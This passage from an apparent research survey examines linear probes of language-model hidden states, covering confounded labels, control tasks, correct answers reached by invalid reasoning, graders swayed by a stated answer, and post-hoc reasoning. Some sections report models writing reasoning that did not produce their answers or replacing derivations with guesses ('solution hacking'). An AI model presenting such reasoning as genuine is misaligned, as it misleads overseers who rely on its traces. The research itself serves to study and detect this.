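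Grading errors can also turn the format of an answer into a cue. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the stored labels marked as wrong some correct answers and answers that the grading program could not read. For the smaller model, 47% of the traces labelled incorrect came from problems whose reference answer was yes, no or a letter. A probe trained on such labels could score higher by recognising these formats.

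A comparison with the baseline can be unfair even when the split and labels are correct. Kirin originally combined 24,576 hidden-state entries with a handful of surface features and compressed them together. The surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so they had almost no effect on the "combined" probe. Compressing only the hidden states fixed this.

### Dataset format in place of reasoning type

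Researchers have also used probes to argue that models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested this claim in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), using Qwen3-14B and 250 questions from each of three datasets. LogiQA 2.0 stood for deduction, in which the conclusion must follow from the premises. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, stood for induction, or generalising from examples. αNLI stood for abduction, or choosing the best explanation of observations.

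At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe trained to identify the dataset would have had the same labels. The datasets differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offers two options while the others offer four. The probe also read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so at most it could have detected how the model was about to reason.

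Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the hidden states. They predicted each entry of the hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the response length, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, and chance was 33.3%. They conclude that format accounted for the entire separation.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Suppose one entry of the hidden state averages 3 on deductive questions, 1 on inductive ones and 2 on abductive ones. Because each reasoning type comes from its own dataset, subtracting whatever the dataset's identity predicts brings all three averages to about zero, whether the difference came from vocabulary or from a real representation of deduction. Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained with the usual logistic loss minimises that loss by setting all its weights to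 zero. The fall to chance was therefore nearly certain before anyone ran the experiment.

The study shows that 100% accuracy in this design is not evidence for separate reasoning types, but it does not settle whether the model represents them. The team acknowledge that removing information about which dataset a question came from may also remove genuine signal. They leave a milder test, which would remove only option count and length, for future work. They also found that a probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so the number of options cannot be the only cue.

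The steering experiment used at most 15 questions, too few to be conclusive. Steering from one supposed type towards another corrected 40% of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

Other studies remove less. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) subtracts only the linear effect of prompt length from each entry of the hidden state, and compares the resulting probe with a baseline that uses only prompt length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* leaves the hidden states unchanged and removes the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and answer format from the probe's score. Both methods can show how much a probe relies on these cues, but neither can separate a cue from the target property if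 the two always occur together.

The better solution is to build a dataset in which the cue doesn't predict the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or serving an ordinary user. If all the tests look like benchmarks and all the ordinary requests are casual, a probe reaches nearly 100% accuracy from format alone. The study therefore adds casually worded tests and benchmark-style ordinary requests, and matches the lengths of casual requests to those of benchmark questions. The same design would work for reasoning types, with deductive, inductive and abductive questions that share one subject, layout and number of options.

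### Control tasks and selectivity

The worry that a probe's success may not reflect the property of interest is older than reasoning models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech finds grammar in the hidden states or learns the labels itself. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag. For example, "dog" might always get tag 17, wherever it occurs. The tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. They defined

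selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech and 92.8% accurate on the random tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

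Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, at 26.0 points against 31.4. One explanation is that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and the word often indicates its part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues later objected that the control task is a simple memory exercise that does not resemble language, because each word keeps one tag, whereas real words such as "love" can change their part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags, since hidden states identify words and so can also help.

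*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Labels that a probe can learn quickly from few examples need fewer bits, so this measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as the probe's final accuracy. It also needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity does.

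Control tasks do not solve the difficulty problem. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property, but a probe that reads only difficulty can also have high selectivity. In the example of easy and hard questions, that probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the real task. In the control task, every question gets a random label, and no probe can predict the labels of questions outside the training set, so the AUROC is 0.50. The probe's selectivity is the difference, 0.40, even though it reads nothing about the reasoning. Control tasks can expose a probe that memorises its training data, but not one that relies on difficulty, because difficulty is a real pattern that carries over to new questions.

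Random labels can still help find faults in a test. Kirin's ranking probes, trained on shuffled labels, picked a best candidate 33 to 42% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. Kirin does not know why, so compares each probe with its own shuffled control. Choosing the best of many layers can also produce a score above chance. Ishraq and colleagues found that their contest's official probe baseline reported 58.4% accuracy, but its fits averaged 50.1% across layers. Choosing the layer without using the test data gave 55.2%.

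Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran control tasks alongside probes of reasoning traces. They patched each hidden state from a written trace into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. On 25 tasks, linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These labels are closer to the model's computation than an answer key is, because each records the effect of an intervention. But they don't identify sound reasoning, since a state that only carries the correct answer would also count as recovering.

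A more radical proposal is to train models without correctness labels. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with random rewards. These rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from something else, such as abilities the model already had. In one experiment, a version of OLMo-2 7B started at 20.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. The team trained it on strings of random tokens with instructions to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instructions, no run exceeded 23%. The method measures what a model can readily learn to do. It does not assess individual attempts, and identifying the best run still requires an answer key.

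### Separating the model's errors from the probe's

When a probe reads the wrong value from a hidden state, the model may represent that wrong value, or the hidden state may not distinguish it from the right one, so the probe's output is only a guess. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases, and its confidence may be high in both.

A split-half test can help show whether a probe's errors reflect wrong values that the model represents or are random. The researcher divides the training data in two, trains a new probe on each half, and compares them on cases the original probe got wrong. Both new probes should usually find the same value if the model represents a definite but wrong one, and they should often disagree if the original errors were random.

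In one experiment, for example, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 synthetic logs from a login system that locks an account after three failed attempts. The logs never stated whether the account was locked, so the model had to infer this from the events. A linear probe identified the session's state, out of six possibilities, 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a text baseline. Where the order of events mattered, the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4%, which suggests that the model was tracking the order of events.

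However, the probe could not reliably tell two failed attempts from a locked account. When order mattered, it chose correctly between those two states only 50.8% of the time. It was typically 79 to 93% confident in its mistakes, but two probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed only 34% of the time. It is more likely that the probe was guessing than that the model had miscounted.

Two probes may disagree even when the model does represent the count, because a probe trained on half the data is less precise and the count might be recoverable only with a nonlinear probe. They can also agree merely because both have learned the same cue. In these logs, the probe recognised two failures 82% of the time immediately after the second failure, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful entries. Most of the errors were predictions of "locked". Two probes that both associated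 a long run of uneventful entries with a locked account would agree even if the model had never counted the failures.

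## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

Valid reasoning and correct answers usually occur together, so researchers cannot tell from most traces whether a probe detects valid reasoning or only correct answers. The informative traces have one without the other, such as a trace that gets the correct answer, 1/4, by striking out the 6s in 16/64.

Suppose answer and reasoning agree in 970 of 1,000 ordinary traces. Researchers could also build a crossed set, in which all four combinations are equally common:

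| Answer | Reasoning | Ordinary set | Crossed set | Prediction of a probe that reads only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 680 | 250 | Valid (right) |
| Correct | Invalid | 20 | 250 | Valid (wrong) |
| Wrong | Valid | 10 | 250 | Invalid (wrong) |
| Wrong | Invalid | 290 | 250 | Invalid (right) |

This probe is 97% accurate on the ordinary set but only 50% accurate, which is chance, on the crossed set. A simpler test uses only solutions with correct answers, half of them reached by valid reasoning. Since every answer is correct, a probe can beat chance only by using something other than the answer's correctness.

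### How common these cases are

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, and physicists and other language models looked for the first false step. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, but 24 of those (16%) contained an error. A checker that looked only at the final answers would miss all 24, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on flawed and on clean solutions) would be 0.888.

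Most of the 24 errors did not affect the argument. Eight were in lines of thought that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the requested answer. The supporting argument failed in only two solutions, 1.3% of those with correct answers. In one of them, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was still correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. These counts are uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions.

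Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They studied 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for "solution hacking", in which a model replaces the essential derivation with a search, a guess or a remembered formula. A panel of three language models classified 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1 as solution hacking, with the other models in between. Across solutions with either correct or wrong answers, the rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

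Solution hacking can still be valid reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. The paper counts this as a hack because the model skipped the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding primes with the right product proves the answer. Other hacks leave the answer unproved, such as inferring a general rule from a few cases.

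The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks that experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in this sample, where experts found hacks in 35% of solutions. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses in any sample where fewer than about 30% of solutions contained hacks. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also hard to compare with most of the others because no model judged its own work. Flagging a Gemini solution required both remaining judges to agree, while two of three were enough for models outside the panel.

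Two earlier papers call these cases "false positives". *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found them across many models and datasets. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Those answers came from 32 questions chosen because a baseline model had used flawed reasoning every time it answered them correctly, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in general.

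### Grading flawed solutions with correct answers

Clear natural cases are too rare to train and test a probe, so researchers have made them deliberately. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Mingzhong Sun, Teresa Yeo and colleagues built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset, or VAIR. It contains 1,001 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer collection of solutions written by language models. The team introduced one of four flaws into each case and kept the original answer:

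- **Missing premises (258 cases).** The team deleted a fact from the problem, but the solution still uses it.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** The steps appear in random order, so some use results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning (228).** The solution lacks an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the solution to assert the answer in ornate academic language instead of deriving it.

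Two control sets each contained 861 solutions to the original problems. One had valid solutions with correct answers, and the other had flawed solutions with wrong answers. Nine models solved the original problems and graded all three sets from 0 to 3. The team counted a grade as right if it was 3 for a valid solution or below 3 for a flawed one. They also tested 195 US adults, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

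| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade a valid solution with a correct answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a correct answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On flawed solutions with correct answers, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. The comparison with people somewhat favours the people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which the models did worse. When the team generated 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals, five models still caught 89% to nearly 100% of them, so writing style does not explain the models' success on wrong answers.

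Training a model to score individual steps did not remove the weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with correct answers. The team suggests that the labels may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the correct answer. A strong model can fill a gap or fix the order of steps as it continues, so a flawed step may get a good label.

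Whether some of the flaws count as errors depends on how strict the grader is. In one problem, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he rode 25 miles between stops. It never subtracts the 15 miles explicitly, but 25 does follow from the problem. DeepSeek-R1 gave the solution full marks, explaining that the missing step was implied. Graders had instructions to penalise logical leaps, so the solution should have lost marks, but the model had not accepted a false inference. People also scored close to chance on missing steps. Yeadon's team would not have counted an omitted step as an error unless the solution also stated something false.

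### Whether hidden states register the flaw

A model that judges a flawed solution correct might still represent the flaw internally. The VAIR team tested this on GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model judged solutions correct or incorrect, and a linear probe read its hidden state at the last token of the solution, before the model began judging. All the solutions in this test had correct answers, so the probe could not succeed by telling right answers from wrong ones.

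The team trained the probe on valid solutions that the model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. At the best layer of GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds. The team then applied the probe to flawed solutions that the model had accepted, and its accuracy fell below 50%. The paper concludes that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

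This conclusion does not follow, because validity always matched the model's own verdict in the training data. A probe that had learned to predict the verdict would classify both kinds of training case perfectly and misclassify every flawed solution the model accepted. The team also trained a probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to chance, as expected. This shows the original probe had found a real pattern, but not whether that pattern was validity or the model's upcoming verdict.

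The type of flaw is another possible explanation. GPT-oss-20B rejected 93.7% of circular solutions but only 22.8% of shuffled ones. At these rates, circular solutions would make up about 40% of the rejected flawed solutions and about 4% of the accepted ones. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the ornate academic language of circular solutions, which would be little help in finding shuffled steps.

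Even comparing a probe's accuracy on accepted flawed solutions with 50% is misleading, because these solutions are all invalid and a probe that called everything invalid would score 100%. A better test is whether the probe flags them more often than it flags valid solutions. If it flagged 45% of the flawed solutions and 11% of the valid ones, its accuracy on the flawed solutions would be below 50%, but its yes-or-no verdicts would still partly separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.67.

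A second probe addresses the main problem. The team trained it on all three kinds of solution, labelled by true validity, so that predicting the model's verdict was no longer enough. The paper reports that its accuracy on accepted flawed solutions stayed near 50%, and describes these as linearly inseparable from valid reasoning. However, an appendix breaks the results down by type of flaw and gives a different picture. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that each model rejected, followed by the share that the probe flagged:

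| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100.0% / 98.1% |
| Missing premises | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77.2% of the shuffled solutions. Even if the probe flagged every shuffled solution the model rejected, it must also have flagged at least 79% of those the model accepted, or 61.2% of all shuffled solutions. The same calculation gives a minimum of 27% for missing reasoning and no minimum for missing premises. Averaged over all four flaws, the minimum is a little under 50%, so the appendix is consistent with the overall result. The average combines one flaw that the probe detects well with others that it may often miss.

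Detecting shuffled steps may not require a representation of validity. The last calculation in an ordinary solution usually produces the answer, but one shuffled solution in the dataset ends by calculating 24/4 = 6 and then gives the answer as 19. A probe at the last token could learn to detect this mismatch, and so could a simple text baseline. The appendix figures cover only flawed solutions, so how informative they are depends on how many valid solutions the same probe flags.

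The team also tracked the signal during grading by training a new probe at each of ten points in the grading trace, again using only cases where the verdict was right. For GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability of validity stayed near 1 for accepted valid solutions and near 0 for rejected flawed ones. For accepted flawed solutions, it started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The team interprets this rise as the correct answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the flaw. But a probe that predicts the verdict would behave the same way, because the team selected only flawed solutions that the model went on to accept. The starting value is more informative because it was lower on average than for valid solutions, which suggests that the model's assessment of the flawed ones was initially less settled.

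### What other probes could find

The VAIR probes were linear and read one token at a time, so the hidden states may contain information the probes missed. A nonlinear probe might recover more, although it might also do more of the checking itself. Probing at a different token might also help, because a gap or false step in the middle of a solution may be easier to detect where it occurs than at the end. Sun and colleagues' arithmetic detectors, for example, read the hidden state at each equation.

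In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of layer also matters in four small models. The models read short word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and judged whether each solution was valid. They often caught an error when the two stated results differed, but rarely when both were the same wrong number. Qwen2.5-1.5B was 12% accurate on those cases, although it could compute 5 + 8 correctly.

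The team traced the judgement to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two stated results. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after most of this comparison was done. When the team copied a hidden state from layer 22 into layer 1, accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 points. The model therefore computed the information needed to catch the error, but too late for the check to use it. A probe could have found this information in a late layer but would have missed it in a middle one.

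All of these models judged solutions they had not written. A model may represent the flaw in a shuffled textbook solution differently from a mistake in its own trace. The experiments also don't show whether a model's internal computation was sound, because they didn't test how the model would solve the problem itself. Finding out would require traces from the probed model, including some where it had settled on the answer before writing the argument.

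### Changing the answer and keeping the argument

The VAIR team used activation patching to test whether the correct answer caused the grading failures. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, with whole-number answers, and made a copy of each in which the answer was one higher. They then patched the hidden states at the answer's tokens from the altered copy into a run on the original. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect":

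| Model | Answer replaced in the text | Hidden states patched at all layers | Hidden states patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The team ran the single-layer test at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The verdict clearly depends on the answer, as expected, because a solution with a wrong final answer should be rejected. Patching every layer at the answer's tokens is close to writing the wrong answer into the text, and the two flip rates are similar for most of the models.

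A flipped verdict also doesn't mean the model has noticed the original flaw. In one case, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the first coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not object to the circular argument. Flip rates did not differ significantly between the four kinds of flaw, as one would expect if the model was reacting mainly to the wrong answer. Patching the same change into valid solutions would help to settle this, because if those verdicts flipped just as often, the effect would have little to do with overlooked flaws.

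Yeadon and colleagues ran a more controlled test using only the text. They had seven language models check 82 physics solutions with wrong answers and flawed reasoning, and varied only what they told the models about the correct answer. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer.

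Some checkers dropped correct criticisms after receiving a false answer. In 177 cases, a checker that had not been given an answer pinpointed the first false step. It then passed the same solution in 55% of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 1% when given the true one. Checkers also flagged clean solutions 58 percentage points more often when told that a wrong answer was correct, and 83% of the new complaints were about a step in the argument rather than the conclusion.

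These results are better evidence that beliefs about the answer affect judgements of the reasoning, because the reasoning and its conclusion stayed the same. However, the model was told the answer, and a model that works it out alone may behave differently. Providing the true answer raised detection by 30 points on solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped on the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, where help was most needed (a change of −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to 3). A training reward based on such a checker could therefore favour arguments that merely look sound.

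### Validity and plausibility in syllogisms

Syllogisms separate a good argument from an acceptable conclusion more cleanly. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Whether the conclusion is actually true is a separate matter. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion but is invalid.

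People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found a similar bias in language models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for its internal basis in ten open models. They used 1,280 syllogisms that cross validity with plausibility, which they define as whether the conclusion is true in the real world. Their measure of the bias is

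content effect = ½[(accuracy on valid, plausible − accuracy on valid, implausible) + (accuracy on invalid, implausible − accuracy on invalid, plausible)].

A content effect of 0 means that a conclusion's plausibility makes no difference to the verdict on average, and 1 means that it fully determines the verdict. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it was 100% accurate on valid syllogisms with plausible conclusions and 61% accurate on those with implausible conclusions. On invalid syllogisms, it was 98% accurate when the conclusion was implausible and 68% accurate when it was plausible. Its content effect was 0.35, which fell to about 0.10 when the model reasoned in writing first.

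The team then computed a "validity direction" by averaging the hidden states just before the model answered "valid" and subtracting the average just before it answered "invalid". They computed a "plausibility direction" from a separate task in which the model judged single statements true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction's similarity to directions from two other classification tasks was between −0.17 and 0.13. In nine of the ten models, steering with either direction could flip more than 75% of judgements on the other task at one or more layers.

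As with the first VAIR probe, the labels came from the model's own verdicts. The "validity direction" is therefore the difference between the model's representations when it is about to answer "valid" and when it is about to answer "invalid", whether or not the syllogism is valid. Part of the overlap may reflect a general direction for approval, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable judgements. The control tasks don't fully rule this out, because the model had to judge whether a request was harmful or which of two terms was broader, and neither task involves endorsing a claim.

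Models with more closely aligned directions tended to show a larger content effect. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 larger when the similarity between directions was 0.1 higher. But written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so the similarity can't fully explain the effect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by steering the model. They subtracted the average hidden state on the true-or-false task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at one layer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was plausible.

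## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A trace can mislead even when every step is valid. For example, a model may recall that 16/64 is 1/4 and then write out a textbook reduction, when it would have given the same answer without writing those steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this post-hoc reasoning in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They use "pre-committed" for an answer that the model settles on before it writes the trace.

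### Testing for an early answer

A question can influence the final answer by two routes. The model can write steps and use them in later passes, or its hidden states can carry an early answer past the steps. To find the second route, researchers first train a probe to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from hidden states before or early in the trace. They then intervene in one of three ways:

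- They delete, shorten or alter the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that text.
- They steer the hidden states along the probe's direction. If the answer changes, that direction can influence it.
- They remove a suspected outside source, such as a hint in the prompt. If the answer changes, it depended on that source.

A probe that predicts a model's answer from its hidden states is not enough to show whether the written reasoning produced that answer. If a sentence mentions an iPhone and a Second World War battle, and the hidden states represent both, a probe can predict that the model will call the sentence anachronistic, even if the model works this out line by line in its written reasoning.

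Another problem with probes that read hidden states inside a trace is that they may detect only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, using 353 traces in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before that first wrong name, one probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. However, for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a probe that pooled the whole trace so far predicted the final answer better than it predicted the next answer mentioned.

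### Answers that are readable before the first step

Cox and colleagues avoided that problem by probing before the trace began. They tested five small models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion) on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a short description, such as the order of three books on a shelf.

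Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the team saved the hidden state at the colon. They averaged the states that preceded a final "yes" and subtracted the average of those that preceded a final "no". They used the difference, w, as the probe and scored each new question by the cosine similarity between w and its hidden state. They used 500 questions per task for training and 500 for testing.

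They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and changed the trace. In one version they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the trace implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Task | AUROC before the trace | Answers changed by deleting the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
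| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted both the models' mistakes and their correct answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUROC was 1.000, although the model was only 87% accurate. A probe that tracked only the truth would have scored roughly 0.87. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

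A readable early answer did not always determine the final one. For Gemma 2 9B on sport, AUROC was 0.96, but deleting the trace changed 52% of the answers. Misleading traces also changed most answers about anachronisms, so the models were still using the text. Even when deleting the trace leaves an answer unchanged, the model may not have had that answer at the colon, because it can still work it out while processing the ellipsis and the words that introduce the answer.

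In the steering test, the team added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control in every model and task. The random vectors often changed up to about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were reduced to guessing. They had less effect on the two largest models, so the difference between w and the control was clearest there.

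Some steered models supported the new answer with false premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others kept true premises but drew the wrong conclusion. In one trace, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest." In a sample of 200 steered traces that GPT-5-mini classified, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow.

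The steering also continued through the answer tokens, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

The results were weaker for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Its early AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering along w changed hardly any more answers than the control. However, probes can detect some decisions early in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), linear probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, before either model wrote anything.

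### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared their pooled probe with two other ways to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would finally choose. Forced answering cuts the reasoning trace short and makes the model choose immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the same partial trace and identifies which option, if any, the text indicates. The team calls the reasoning performative when the probe and forced answering succeed well before the monitor does, and they note that the term does not imply deception.

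On the recall questions of MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227.

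A difference near zero means only that both curves rose at the same rate. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also give a difference of zero, so the starting gap matters too. That gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, a probe could generally predict the larger models' answers to MMLU questions more easily at the start of the trace. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved mostly in the second half.

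Boppana and colleagues also checked whether a written change of mind reflects an internal one. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the option that fits Python 2, then wrote at step 38 that Python 3 behaves differently, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. But on a history question, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

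The probe stayed at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of 522 MMLU traces. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. This twofold difference does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's output.

The timing was also inconsistent. The team looked for changes of mind within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in other windows on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, changes of mind tended to come before the shifts. Other window sizes and thresholds gave different patterns.

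The amount of text that a model could skip also varied with difficulty. When Boppana and colleagues set the probe's confidence threshold at 95%, DeepSeek-R1 could skip 33.4% of its text on GPQA-Diamond, about half the share it could skip on MMLU. GPT-OSS could skip 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond and 61.3% on MMLU. Accuracy stayed at or above 94.9% of its original level in all four cases.

The early part of a reasoning trace can help produce the answer while the later part adds little. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excludes questions that the model answered correctly without a trace. It then cuts off each remaining trace after every sentence, forces an answer each time, and finds the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. On four sets of hard questions, Gemma 4 26B typically reached this point after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

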